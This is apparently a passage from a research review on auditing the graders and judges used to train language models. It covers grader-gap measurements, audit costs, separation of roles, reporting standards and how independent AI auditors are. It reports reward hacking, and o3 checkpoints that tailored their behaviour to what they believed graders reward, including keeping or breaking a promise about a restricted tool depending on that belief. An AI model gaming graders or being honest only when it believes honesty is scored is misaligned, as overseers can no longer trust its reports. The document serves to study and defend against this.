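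To measure this tendency, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the first style:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate when the leadership prefers it}$$

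If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero.

The researchers measured this gap at several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training progressed. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. They checked the measure on a version of gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

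In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. This belief made only a small difference for the early checkpoint.

The study is weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, because it tested intermediate checkpoints without safety training. But it does identify a limit to separate audits. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is grading its honesty, a second grader may give it the same good score as the first. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what the model believes about the grader and measuring how its behavior changes.

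### Objections

Human experts disagree with one another, so an audit has no perfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored 79% to 81% against human graders on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Human graders agree with one another about as closely. An audit therefore cannot settle small differences in matters such as tone or completeness. But experts would agree on many of the worst grader faults, such as rejecting a correct answer because of a full stop or judging answers about a story without seeing the story.

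Audits also cost money, but regrading with a model is cheap compared with training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reported a cost of $133 per 1,000 answers for Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, regrading 300 answers at each of ten checkpoints would cost about $400. Liu and colleagues needed about 120 hours on 64 GPUs to train one policy with a reasoning judge, which would cost about $7,680 even at a dollar per GPU-hour.

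At ten minutes each, 200 expert labels take about 33 hours. Automated judges cannot replace most of these labels for the newest models, because a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

Faults can be cheap to repair once an audit has found them. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another study, making the graders of AI agents harder to exploit reduced successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success on the tasks.

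A check on the grader doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, which is a reply to the objection that the auditor would need its own auditor, and so on without end. Gupta and Joshi describe several studies that used the policy's most common answer as the reference. In one, obtaining correct labels for a well-chosen 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing, but labelling a random 20% did not. In another, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a checking tool accepted were correct. Using the tool's verdicts to give some answers more weight in the vote still improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although using them to discard answers made results worse.

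In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at one step in ten was mostly enough to end a plateau, but not a collapse.

An auditor can help as long as its errors differ from the grader's and the policy does not train on the auditor's verdicts. If a team repeatedly chooses checkpoints or settings by their audit scores, it also selects for the auditor's mistakes, much as training on its verdicts would. The team can guard against this by using some questions and labels only for the final report.

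### Separation in practice

The grader that supplies the reward should not also supply the reported score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) goes further and measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of both the training judge and the rubric. An evaluation that changed only the judge would miss a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not discover that their trained model had become worse overall until the judges stopped using the rubric.

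The team also needs fresh labels for random samples of the policy's outputs from the start, middle and end of training, because the grader's error rates may change.

Every score should be traceable to an exact version of the grader, including the model, prompt, rubric, answer-extraction code and pass mark. Judges that run on a company's servers can become unavailable, which forced Li and colleagues to switch from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment. Liu and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 as a benchmark judge partly because its versions were clearer. If the model being trained grades itself, as in DeepSeek-V4, the team should save the grader at each stage and rescore some old outputs with the new version.

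Someone other than the people training the model should be responsible for the grader. This recommendation is based on incentives, not experiments. People who want a score to rise have a good reason to look for correct answers that the grader rejected, but little reason to look for wrong answers that it accepted. In a small team, two people could audit the graders for each other's projects. The grader's owner should be able to correct it without the trainers' approval, and should publish the old and new scores together after any change.

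### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their graders well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They propose that each study report the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Its name, version and settings for extracting answers; which answers it can handle; how finely it judges and how long its output can be; separately, the grader used for evaluation |
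| Grader errors | Both error rates (or J) and their uncertainty, measured early and late in training on outputs from the policy itself; whether the errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool any model used as a grader; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted score beside the reward; the final and best checkpoints; pass@1 and pass@k; results from several random seeds, or their variance |
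| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model, with a check for memorised answers; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | The accuracy of the rewards, not just of the answers that the policy treats as correct |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; training examples from other models, filtered by their true reward; the grader's verdicts and the code |

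Reporting results for both the best and the final checkpoint shows whether a model declined late in training, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Reward accuracy needs to be measured separately because it can differ greatly from the accuracy of the answers used to assign the rewards. At the start of one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the policy's most common answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the most common answer was wrong, other wrong attempts rarely matched it, so they still correctly received a reward of zero.

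If a team cannot report everything, the most valuable items are probably the grader's error rates at the start and end of training and a trusted score alongside the reward. The protocol does not test whether a rubric measures the right thing, so a team that trains on rubrics should also have experts, or judges not given the rubric, compare outputs from before and after training.

### How independent is an AI auditor?

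Much of the auditing described here relies on language models, which may share the grader's mistakes. In Kohli's test of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. On those 51 items, consulting several of the judges instead of one would have made a wrong verdict look more certain.

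The same model can also fill several roles in one study. Zhang and colleagues, who compared true-or-false verdicts with 0–10 ratings, used gpt-oss-120b to score the trained policies, to check whether the judges' explanations supported their verdicts, and as one of three voters whose majority decided the correct labels. The other two voters, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, make the labels less dependent on gpt-oss-120b, but any preference specific to that model could still affect the policy scores and the check of the explanations.

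Giving the auditor different evidence from the grader probably makes it more independent than choosing a model from another company. An agent that runs the code, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, can find a bug that every judge missed when reading it. Hiding information from the auditor can also help. When Roy and colleagues tested how easily a model could fool a judge, a second model decided whether each high-scoring response really violated the criterion. It saw neither the attack strategy nor the judge's score, so neither could influence its decision.

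AI can also help people inspect a grader. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI to write rubrics that reproduce a reward model's preferences. A judge using such a rubric agreed with one reward model on about 76% of answer pairs, so the rubric doesn't fully capture that model's preferences. But people could read the rubric and see that the reward model gave more weight to concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, than to accuracy. Another reward model, for web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken. Developers who find such preferences can object to them before a policy learns them.
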